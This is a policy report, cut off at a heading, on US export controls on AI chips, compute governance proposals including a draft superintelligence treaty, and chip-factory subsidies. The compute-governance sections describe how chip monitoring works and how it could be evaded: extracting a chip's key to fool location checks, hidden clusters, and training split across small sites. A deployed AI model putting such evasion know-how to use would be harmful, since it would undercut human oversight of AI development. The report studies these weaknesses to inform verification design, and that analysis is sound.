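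Critics of the controls argue that scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive. A Brookings Institution article, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. Supporters reply that the first rule was badly designed and let DeepSeek buy the chips it trained on, which were almost as good as the H100. They also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, argued that the low cost of DeepSeek's V3 model was in line with the usual fall in training costs.

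Supporters of export controls have the stronger argument here. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too. Efficient methods help a developer that is short of chips, but they narrow the gap only while its competitors lack them.

Weak evidence suggests that the controls changed what Chinese developers worked on. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the five weeks before and after each of four American policy announcements. Copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project in the group they associate with China, and by 0.012 in the American group. But they guessed each developer's country from the time of day, and the hours they assigned to China include most of Europe's working day. DeepSeek also released V3 within five weeks of the last announcement,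 which would have increased copying whatever the United States did.

Researchers found that China published more papers on saving compute, relative to the United States, after October 2022. They subtracted the American count from the Chinese one, so general growth in Chinese AI research would also have raised the result.

### Shortages, delays and distillation

Chinese developers have been open about their lack of compute. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. A month later Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

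More companies reported trouble after the United States announced its restrictions on foreign data centres in November 2026. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule would affect training and that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer. He said that running models for users and selling cloud services were unaffected for now. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and recover in 2028 (EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026)). Tencent and Alibaba had little to gain from giving shareholders bad news, though a company can blame chips for its own mistakes.

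Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. Anonymous sources familiar with the company expect this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Their forecast concerns an extreme case, but if accurate, it suggests that Moonshot rents a large part of its computing power abroad.

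Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but did not. The chip rule can hardly have caused this delay, since it took effect only on 19 November. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The source expected the chip rule to cause further delay, perhaps until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that both measures have also delayed DeepSeek.

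Distillation, which trains a model on a more capable model's answers, can partly replace compute because the more capable model's developer has already used compute to find out what a good answer looks like. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier. DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages in V3's training text contained some.

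If Chinese developers have relied heavily on distillation, the small gap in 2025 and 2026 overstates what they could do with their own chips. Better safeguards against distillation could then widen the gap even if China's chip supply didn't change, and people could easily credit the chip controls by mistake. Z.AI also has other ways to save compute. In late November it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says performs like models three or four times as large.

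### What a larger lead would be worth

Rhodium Group describes two camps in Washington. Anthropic and many security hawks want strict controls because they expect AI to take over much of AI research soon, which could quickly widen a lead of a few months. Anthropic also wants American companies to slow down for safety, but thinks they can reasonably do so only if China slows down too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his allies expect more gradual progress. They say that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, while strict controls would push it to become independent sooner. Both sides have commercial reasons for their views, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants Chinese customers.

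Rhodium estimated the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030 under two export policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies. The stricter one ends H200 licences and enforces the rules on smuggling and foreign data centres.

| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |
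| Stricter policy | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is right that Chinese chip production would grow rapidly under strict controls and slowly otherwise, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would leave China better placed after 2030, because it would have its own chip industry, but the United States would have had a larger lead until then. Rhodium puts that lead at 12-fold in 2027 under the stricter policy, compared with sevenfold under the looser one.

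By the formula above, a 12-fold compute lead instead of a sevenfold one would delay Chinese models by only about two and a half months. But the controls affect the use of AI much more than its quality. A country with a twelfth of the compute can run about a twelfth as many copies of the same model. Having fewer users may also slow model improvement, because developers can train on user feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies this feedback as an area where closed developers could pull ahead.

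### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

The best evidence for Huang's warning comes from a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China of goods with military uses. In 2006 the United States planned to restrict 77 categories of these goods, but it dropped 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

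The affected companies' imports of the restricted goods fell by almost 90% from the United States and by 55% overall, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The companies raised their research spending by 49% and applied for 41% more patents. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted goods.

Patents measure effort more than success, and the 2007 list contained nothing as hard to copy as an EUV machine. Officials also dropped the 18 categories for having less military value or more foreign suppliers, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that controls have no effect on Chinese innovation.

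CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese products will have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share can rise without Chinese production rising. For example, if China bought three million foreign accelerators and one million domestic ones, and controls then cut the foreign ones to one million, the domestic share would double from 25% to 50% while the total supply halved.

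China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and set up the Big Fund in 2014. The controls brought that industry more customers among Chinese AI companies, which had mostly preferred Nvidia. Lau expects the controls to slow Chinese AI for now but help Chinese suppliers catch up later, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) largely agree. How long the slowdown lasts depends mainly on China's progress in high-bandwidth memory and lithography, where it is furthest behind.

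### Costs to American companies

American chip companies argue that they need Chinese revenue to pay for research. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists, compared with similar suppliers in the same industry. Share prices fell by 2.5% more than expected, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and all suppliers together $130 billion. Revenue, profits and employment fell too. The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that weren't on the lists, and over the next three years they did not make up for the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

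Their data end at about the time the AI chip rules began, so these results are weak evidence about Nvidia, whose customers elsewhere want more chips than it can deliver. When a ban frees factory capacity for a chip that an American buyer wants, Nvidia may lose almost nothing. It loses much more on products designed only for China. After the H20 ban in April 2025, it wrote off $4.5 billion and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, about 15% of what its revenue would otherwise have been.

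CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that companies affected by the October 2022 rules had so far increased their research spending and patent filings more than a comparison group. CSIS suggests the AI boom may explain this, since the affected companies were the ones selling AI chips. They might have spent even more on research with revenue from China.

The largest estimates of harm assume much broader controls than those in place. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimates that if American chipmakers lost the entire Chinese market, it would eliminate almost 500,000 jobs in industries that depend on the chip industry. The actual controls cover a small part of that market, so the figure shows the risk of expanding them rather than the harm they have done so far.

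### Chinese restrictions on minerals

China has responded with export controls of its own. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in some specialised chips. China produces about 98% of the world's gallium. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a total ban on the two would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, which is small relative to its size.

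Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, give China more influence. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of them in response to American tariffs, and within weeks a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car factory for a week. That October China announced much wider rules, days after BIS had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year, so China's threat had forced the United States to give up a chip control, at least temporarily. Rhodium Group thinks fear of more retaliation will probably keep the United States from fully committing to strict controls.

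China's influence may also weaken as China uses it. Liu and colleagues cite research on its 2010 cuts to rare-earth exports, which led other countries to develop new supplies and companies worldwide to innovate. American chip controls encourage Chinese substitutes in the same way, though a new mine or refinery is probably easier to build than an EUV machine.

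## Using the chip supply chain to regulate AI development

The United States uses the chip supply chain to hold back AI development in China. Some researchers want governments to use it to find out who is training large AI models anywhere in the world and to stop training that looks too dangerous, an approach they call compute governance.

Chips appeal to regulators mainly because the alternatives are so hard to control. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model's weights, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares them with nuclear technology. Each item that the main nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to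 three companies capable of them. But chips are easier to smuggle because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes, border guards can detect radioactive material, while a chip gives off no such signal.

### From counting chips to checking training runs

Belfield would build the system in stages. Manufacturers would give each advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a registry. Owners would record every transfer, and auditors would make random visits to check that the chips were at their registered locations. Later chips would have built-in features to help with these checks. Countries that didn't regulate AI to an agreed standard couldn't import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join.

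Regulators need to know what chips are used for, which the chips' location doesn't show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator records every job and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

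Suppose training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are banned. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so reaching the limit takes about 690,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a banned run, and unexplained hours from different months and sites can add up to one. Computers that both sides trust are also hard to obtain. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of a cluster's activity without such computers, though inspectors would still have to interpret it.

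Inspectors could also slow the links between chips, which would make large training runs impractical while letting the chips run models for users. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turn these ideas into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they think it could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions.

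| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |
| Other runs of more than 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The 100-day run in the earlier example used 350 times as much compute as the draft allows. Even DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have been illegal.

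Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a declared site and to register the chips. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

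Monitors would track new chips from the fab to the data centre and watch the production of high-bandwidth memory. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The two leading governments could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead. In data centres, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the chips were being used for. If they couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

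Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. Their draft also lets people keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later cast doubt on whether this is still true of today's models. An agreement signed now would probably have to control how people use models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking for training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests automatically scanning all requests and answers on monitored chips for signs of banned research, but this would miss research on hidden chips.

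### Which mechanisms exist

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Export controls, site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough estimates from power use, reporting of large training runs |
| Needs engineering | Chip registry, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
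| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a training run only if several governments approve |

Governments don't yet make full use of the chip supply chain to regulate AI development. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it relies on the developers' own compute figures. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

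Location checks are the closest to becoming law. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, since the network may be busy. A smuggler could defeat the check by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and putting it in a computer near the server.

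Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) says that developers have demonstrated location checks on H100 chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a more cautious September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that these checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. It also warns that the checks have serious shortcomings and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

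The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in a forbidden country. A draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) allows site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or timed location checks. In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could track the chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

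In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence act. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrive. The bill also leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where most AI computing power is, and it covers the location of chips but not their use. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that export enforcement is a useful trial for tools that a later AI agreement would need.

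The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mostly in the third group. In one off-switch design, each chip has 10,000 small security blocks that disable parts of it unless they regularly receive a signed authorisation. The blocks would take up only about half a percent of an H100's transistors, but nobody has built this design. Ansari cites an estimate that such features take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

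A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip. Ansari argues that this is tolerable, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, and inspectors need only find signs of tampering. A backdoor added at the foundry would be worse, since it would affect every chip made there. Scher and Thiergart would start with inspectors, who can do much of the checking while the technology matures.

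### Hidden chips, better algorithms and scattered training

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, lists 15 developments that would make this harder and considers only four of them readily reversible. Barnett bases these ratings on personal judgement and admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many.

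Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a figure used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with legal powers and spies should do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other kinds of monitoring do. Satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, while the draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

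Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on their absolute number rather than their share of the total, so old chips would still matter after new ones outnumber them. They would search for hidden chips with sales records, electricity data, informants and surprise inspections. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find because they leave the fewest records.

Better algorithms make even small clusters more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to 0.6 of an H100 after three years to stay equally strict. Officials would then have to monitor single chips, and eventually home computers. The decline could be faster, since Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest improvements help large training runs most, small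 clusters will gain more slowly than these rates suggest.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on more efficient training as well. They think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. These measures would work much less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

Developers could also spread a banned training run over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are tiny compared with frontier ones, and nobody knows whether the method can work at that scale. If spreading out the run lost no efficiency, 100 sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. The draft treaty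 limits the memory of unmonitored clusters and restricts research on distributed training. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled operator might disguise it.

### The conflict with industrial policy

Barnett wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated, because a few factories are easier to monitor than many. But governments that subsidise new fabs want to spread production out, largely because a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply.

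The conflict is fairly small for fabs in allied countries. When TSMC opens a plant in Arizona, monitors have another site to visit but no new company to deal with. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so a few dozen fabs should be manageable. Barnett's minimum condition is that chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept monitoring.

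Including Taiwan in a treaty that China would help to lead would be awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

A separate Chinese supply chain would make it harder to regulate AI through chips. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to stop production from spreading, but in a game-theory model that Ansari cites, very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. If China could make competitive accelerators in large numbers, it could supply countries that refused to join an agreement, which would greatly weaken Belfield's main incentive to join. Monitors would also need China's permission to enter its fabs, and the United States may have less to offer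 in return for that access the longer it relies on controls alone.

The draft treaty also conflicts with industrial policy more directly, because it restricts research on better AI chips and the processes for making them. A government that signed it would have to stop or closely supervise some of the work its chip subsidies now support.

### Privacy and control

Monitoring AI development can require companies and armies to expose secrets. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a run of more than 10²² FLOP would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. The inspectors would be supervised and couldn't take copies away, but companies and armies would still be letting a rival country's officials into their data centres. Timed location checks are much less intrusive because they reveal only roughly where a chip is. Ansari doubts that engineering can remove the conflict between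 monitoring and secrecy, since methods that reveal less usually provide weaker proof of compliance.

The system would also give a few governments great power over everyone else. A French university that wanted to train a model on 16 H100s for two weeks would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If the chips had remote off-switches, whoever issued the authorisations could shut down another country's AI.

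Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could give between one and ten people control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade governments that expect superintelligence soon, but others may mainly see a loss of control over their own economies. Some designers would share the power by requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve each authorisation. Nobody has worked out such a scheme in detail, and Ansari expects other countries to reject any design that gives a single state that power.

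## How governments subsidise chip factories and what the money has bought

Governments are paying to build chip factories in more places, which would make AI chips harder for inspectors to monitor than if a few factories kept making all of them. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories and created a tax credit that may cost several times as much. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the European Union and India have their own programmes.

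### Why a profitable industry might need public money

TSMC keeps about two-thirds of its revenue after production costs. Economists usually justify subsidising such a profitable industry on the grounds that its investments benefit people who don't pay for them. In chipmaking, companies learn from each other's production. In Irwin and Klenow's data on memory chips, each chip that one company made gave every other company about as much experience as making 0.3 chips of its own. At that rate, a company with ten competitors that makes a million chips gives them as much experience in total as making about three million chips. It earns nothing from that benefit, so it makes fewer chips than would be best for the industry as a whole.

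Many of those competitors are abroad, and they learn just as much as domestic ones. Goldberg and colleagues also find international spillovers among foundries, probably through the chip designers and suppliers that work with them. A government that subsidises learning therefore helps its foreign rivals learn, which makes subsidies look better for the world but worse for the country that pays. These spillovers aren't automatic, because companies can withhold what they know from particular countries.

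Security of supply is a stronger national argument for subsidies. In Bloomberg's scenario of a war over Taiwan, American output falls by 6.6%, or about $2.1 trillion. If the chance of such a war is 1% each year, the expected loss is $21 billion a year. New fabs that reduced the loss by a tenth would be worth $2.1 billion a year and would repay $39 billion of subsidies in about 19 years, ignoring interest. If the chance is 3%, they would take about six years. Nobody knows the real probability, and much of the loss is unrelated to chips.

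Chip buyers won't pay for enough of this insurance themselves, because a company that buys more expensive American wafers bears the whole extra cost, while its customers and the armed forces would share the benefit in a crisis.

### Subsidy races and fabs that companies would build anyway

Governments can bid against each other for the same factory. If a company plans to build one fab and two governments each offer it $7 billion, the winner spends $7 billion without increasing the number of fabs in the world. The bidding is less wasteful if it adds capacity during a shortage, and Goldberg and colleagues point out that subsidies can have positive global effects when other countries share the learning. They also find that China's support for its chip industry is not exceptional relative to the size of its market, which weakens the argument that other governments are only responding to China.

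A second objection is that companies may collect money for fabs they had already decided to build. The cost then depends on how much of the investment is really new:

public cost per extra dollar invested = subsidy rate ÷ share of investment that depends on the subsidy

A 35% subsidy costs the government 70 cents for each extra dollar of investment if half of the investment depends on the subsidy. If only a fifth does, the government pays $1.75 per extra dollar, and it could have built the extra fabs itself for less.

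It is hard to tell how much of this investment would have happened without subsidies. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and Samsung its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021, both before the CHIPS Act passed, but they may already have been counting on subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes how TSMC and Samsung postponed production while waiting for federal money, and how GlobalFoundries reportedly held back its building plans until the Act passed. These delays suggest the money mattered, though a company has good reason to wait for a subsidy even if it doesn't need one.

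### What earlier programmes achieved

Japan's VLSI project, which ran from 1976 to 1980, is the best-known success. It funded research on very-large-scale integration, meaning chips with far more transistors than those of the day. It cost about ¥70 billion, then roughly $300 million, and the trade ministry paid about 40% of that. Five companies, including NEC and Toshiba, shared a laboratory but did most of the work in their own. Within a few years Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in DRAM, and Nikon and Canon had become serious makers of lithography machines.

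The project probably helped, but the companies also invested heavily themselves, and their own electronics divisions bought many of the chips. Since they learned no faster than others, their success in DRAM seems to have come more from making so many chips than from unusual skill in improving yield.

American chipmakers complained that Japanese companies were selling below cost. Under the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986, Japan's government promised to stop this and to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan. A side letter mentioned a target of 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In 1987 the United States put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods because it judged that Japan was not complying. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from less than 10% to about 20% by the end of 1992.

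The price rules had worse effects. They contributed to a DRAM shortage in 1988, when American computer makers paid much more for memory and Japanese chipmakers made large profits. Few American chipmakers gained from the higher prices, because Intel and most others had already left the DRAM business, but Samsung, which the agreement did not cover, gained a great deal.

In 1987 fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it from the US defence research agency DARPA. In 1996 Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and found that membership reduced research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year. This suggests that SEMATECH let its members share work that each had been doing separately. If it had mainly made them pay for useful research that each would otherwise have left to its rivals,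 their total spending should have risen.

SEMATECH's members saved more on research than the consortium's whole budget. Reducing duplicated research is a gain, but a consortium that saves its members so much money shouldn't need a subsidy, and the members continued without federal money after 1996. The comparison with non-members is imperfect because SEMATECH included most of the large American chipmakers, which left mainly smaller companies to compare them with. American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s, but Intel's success in PC processors and Korean competition with Japan in memory explain much of that.

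### Grants and loans under the CHIPS Act

A company that wants a CHIPS Act grant first signs preliminary terms with the Commerce Department, which then investigates the project before making a final award. Commerce pays the grant in stages as the company reaches agreed milestones, so the government doesn't pay for work that hasn't been done. This means the company has to find the money for each stage first. The process was also slow, and Commerce didn't announce its first final award until September 2024, two years after the Act passed.

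By the end of January 2025, the US Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies a total of up to $30.7 billion in grants for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans. About 59% of the grant money was for leading-edge logic chips and 20% for leading-edge memory. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's figures, including a later increase for Micron.

| Company | Maximum award, including loans |
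|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion |
| Intel | $7.9 billion |
| Micron | $6.4 billion |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion |
| 13 other companies | $2.6 billion |

About $5 billion of TSMC's award is a loan. A loan costs the government much less than a grant of the same size if the company repays it. If TSMC borrowed all $5 billion at one percentage point below its usual rate, it would save $50 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of a fab.

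Companies have received only part of the money announced. TSMC reported its first payment, $1.5 billion, at the end of 2024. Some payment milestones run until October 2033. Twelve companies with preliminary terms still had no final award in June 2026. The largest of these proposed awards was $750 million for Wolfspeed, which went through bankruptcy in 2025.

President Trump urged Congress in March 2025 to scrap the CHIPS Act. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then told senators that grants of 4% or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. Samsung's grant was nearly 13%. TSMC and Micron brought their percentages below 4% by announcing larger investments, and Micron received another $275 million. No company has publicly given up any money. A lower percentage means taxpayers spend less per dollar invested, but it also makes the grant less likely to have caused the project.

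### What the tax credit is worth

The tax credit is much larger. Under Section 48D of the Internal Revenue Code, a company can claim 35% of the depreciable cost of a factory that makes chips or chipmaking equipment. If the credit is larger than the company's tax bill, the government can pay the difference in cash. In 2025, Congress raised the rate from 25% to 35% for property that enters service from 2026 onward.

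The next table applies the credit to a $20 billion fab, assuming all the spending qualifies. As in the earlier example, the fab makes 40,000 wafers a month and the owner wants the money back over five years.

| | No credit | 25% credit | 35% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from the government | $0 | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| Cost left to the owner | $20 billion | $15 billion | $13 billion |
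| Building and machines, per wafer | $8,300 | $6,300 | $5,400 |

In practice the benefit is somewhat smaller. Land and offices don't qualify, so if they made up a tenth of the cost, the credit would be $6.3 billion. The company also has to subtract the credit from the costs it can later deduct from its profits. With a $7 billion credit and a 21% corporate tax rate, this adds about $1.5 billion in tax over the life of the fab.

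The credit covers only projects that begin construction by 31 December 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* pointed out during the 2025 debate that a higher rate without a later deadline would mostly reward existing projects. A company that had started a $20 billion fab in 2023 expecting a $5 billion credit got another $2 billion for a fab it had already decided to build.

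Nobody knows the credit's full cost yet. Trade associations that want to extend it say in the *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026) that it has led to more than $640 billion of investment. If companies made all of that investment and it qualified at 35%, the credit would cost $224 billion. Some projects will earn only 25% and some will never be built, but even half that amount would be almost three times the $39 billion for grants and loans.

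### Whether the credit subsidises data centres

*CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), a November post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a data-centre subsidy and argues that letting it expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising the AI build-out.

The credit goes to factories, so data centres benefit only if it makes chips cheaper or more plentiful. In the example, it cuts the cost of a wafer by $2,900. At a 60% yield, one wafer provides the dies for about 19 of Nvidia's B200s, so the credit saves about $150 on a product that sells for at least $30,000. A chipmaker with more orders than it can fill has little reason to pass that saving on, and most accelerators still contain dies from Taiwan, where the credit doesn't apply. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted the credit to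 cover AI data centres, servers and parts for the electricity grid. If Congress had agreed, the credit would have subsidised AI hardware directly.

A better argument for letting the credit expire is that AI demand already gives chipmakers plenty of reason to build. Supporters reply that the credit affects where chipmakers build. *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* (Leddy) reports a warning from the industry association SEMI that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan are competing for the same investment with tax breaks and grants. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, compares chips with flat screens. He noted that China made almost no flat panels in 2004 but, after heavy state funding, had 72% of the world market for liquid-crystal displays by 2024, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진* (박지은, 2026).

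Two senators from Texas and Arizona, where Samsung and TSMC have their main American plants, introduced a bill on 19 November to extend the credit by five years. The leaders of both parties on the Senate Finance Committee had called for an extension in August. If Congress does nothing, a $20 billion fab started in January 2027 will cost its owner up to $7 billion more than one started in December 2026. Companies with firm plans can avoid the extra cost, because Treasury rules count a project as started once the company begins significant physical work or spends 5% of the cost. Expiry would mostly affect projects at an earlier stage of planning.

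### Tariffs as an alternative

Trump has argued that tariffs would bring chip factories to the United States more effectively than grants. The 25% tariff he imposed in January 2026 covers only a few advanced chips and exempts those for American data centres. His proclamation in the Federal Register (2026) describes a second phase, with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

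An agreement with Taiwan, announced the next day, shows how such relief could work. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and their government promised at least as much in credit guarantees. In return, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach*, Taiwanese companies that expand their American capacity get better tariff treatment. While a company builds a fab, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned output without paying the chip tariff. For example, a company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month.

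Tariffs cost taxpayers nothing directly, but they raise prices for chip buyers, as the price rules did in 1988. Data centres buy most of the expensive imported chips, so exempting them from a tariff gives chipmakers little reason to move production to the US, while including them slows the AI build-out. Officials were due to review the exemption by 1 July 2026, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported in late August that they had published nothing.

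In October, CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, estimated in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of building data centres and put $900 billion of investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk. CCIA presents this as a cost of about $180 billion a year, which is the $900 billion divided by five years. The estimate therefore seems to treat every cancelled investment as a complete loss, although investors could put the money into something else.

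The 15.6% figure is more useful. It means a company with a fixed budget would get about 13% less computing power, roughly what it gains from four months of improvement in AI chips at the recent rate.

### TSMC in Arizona

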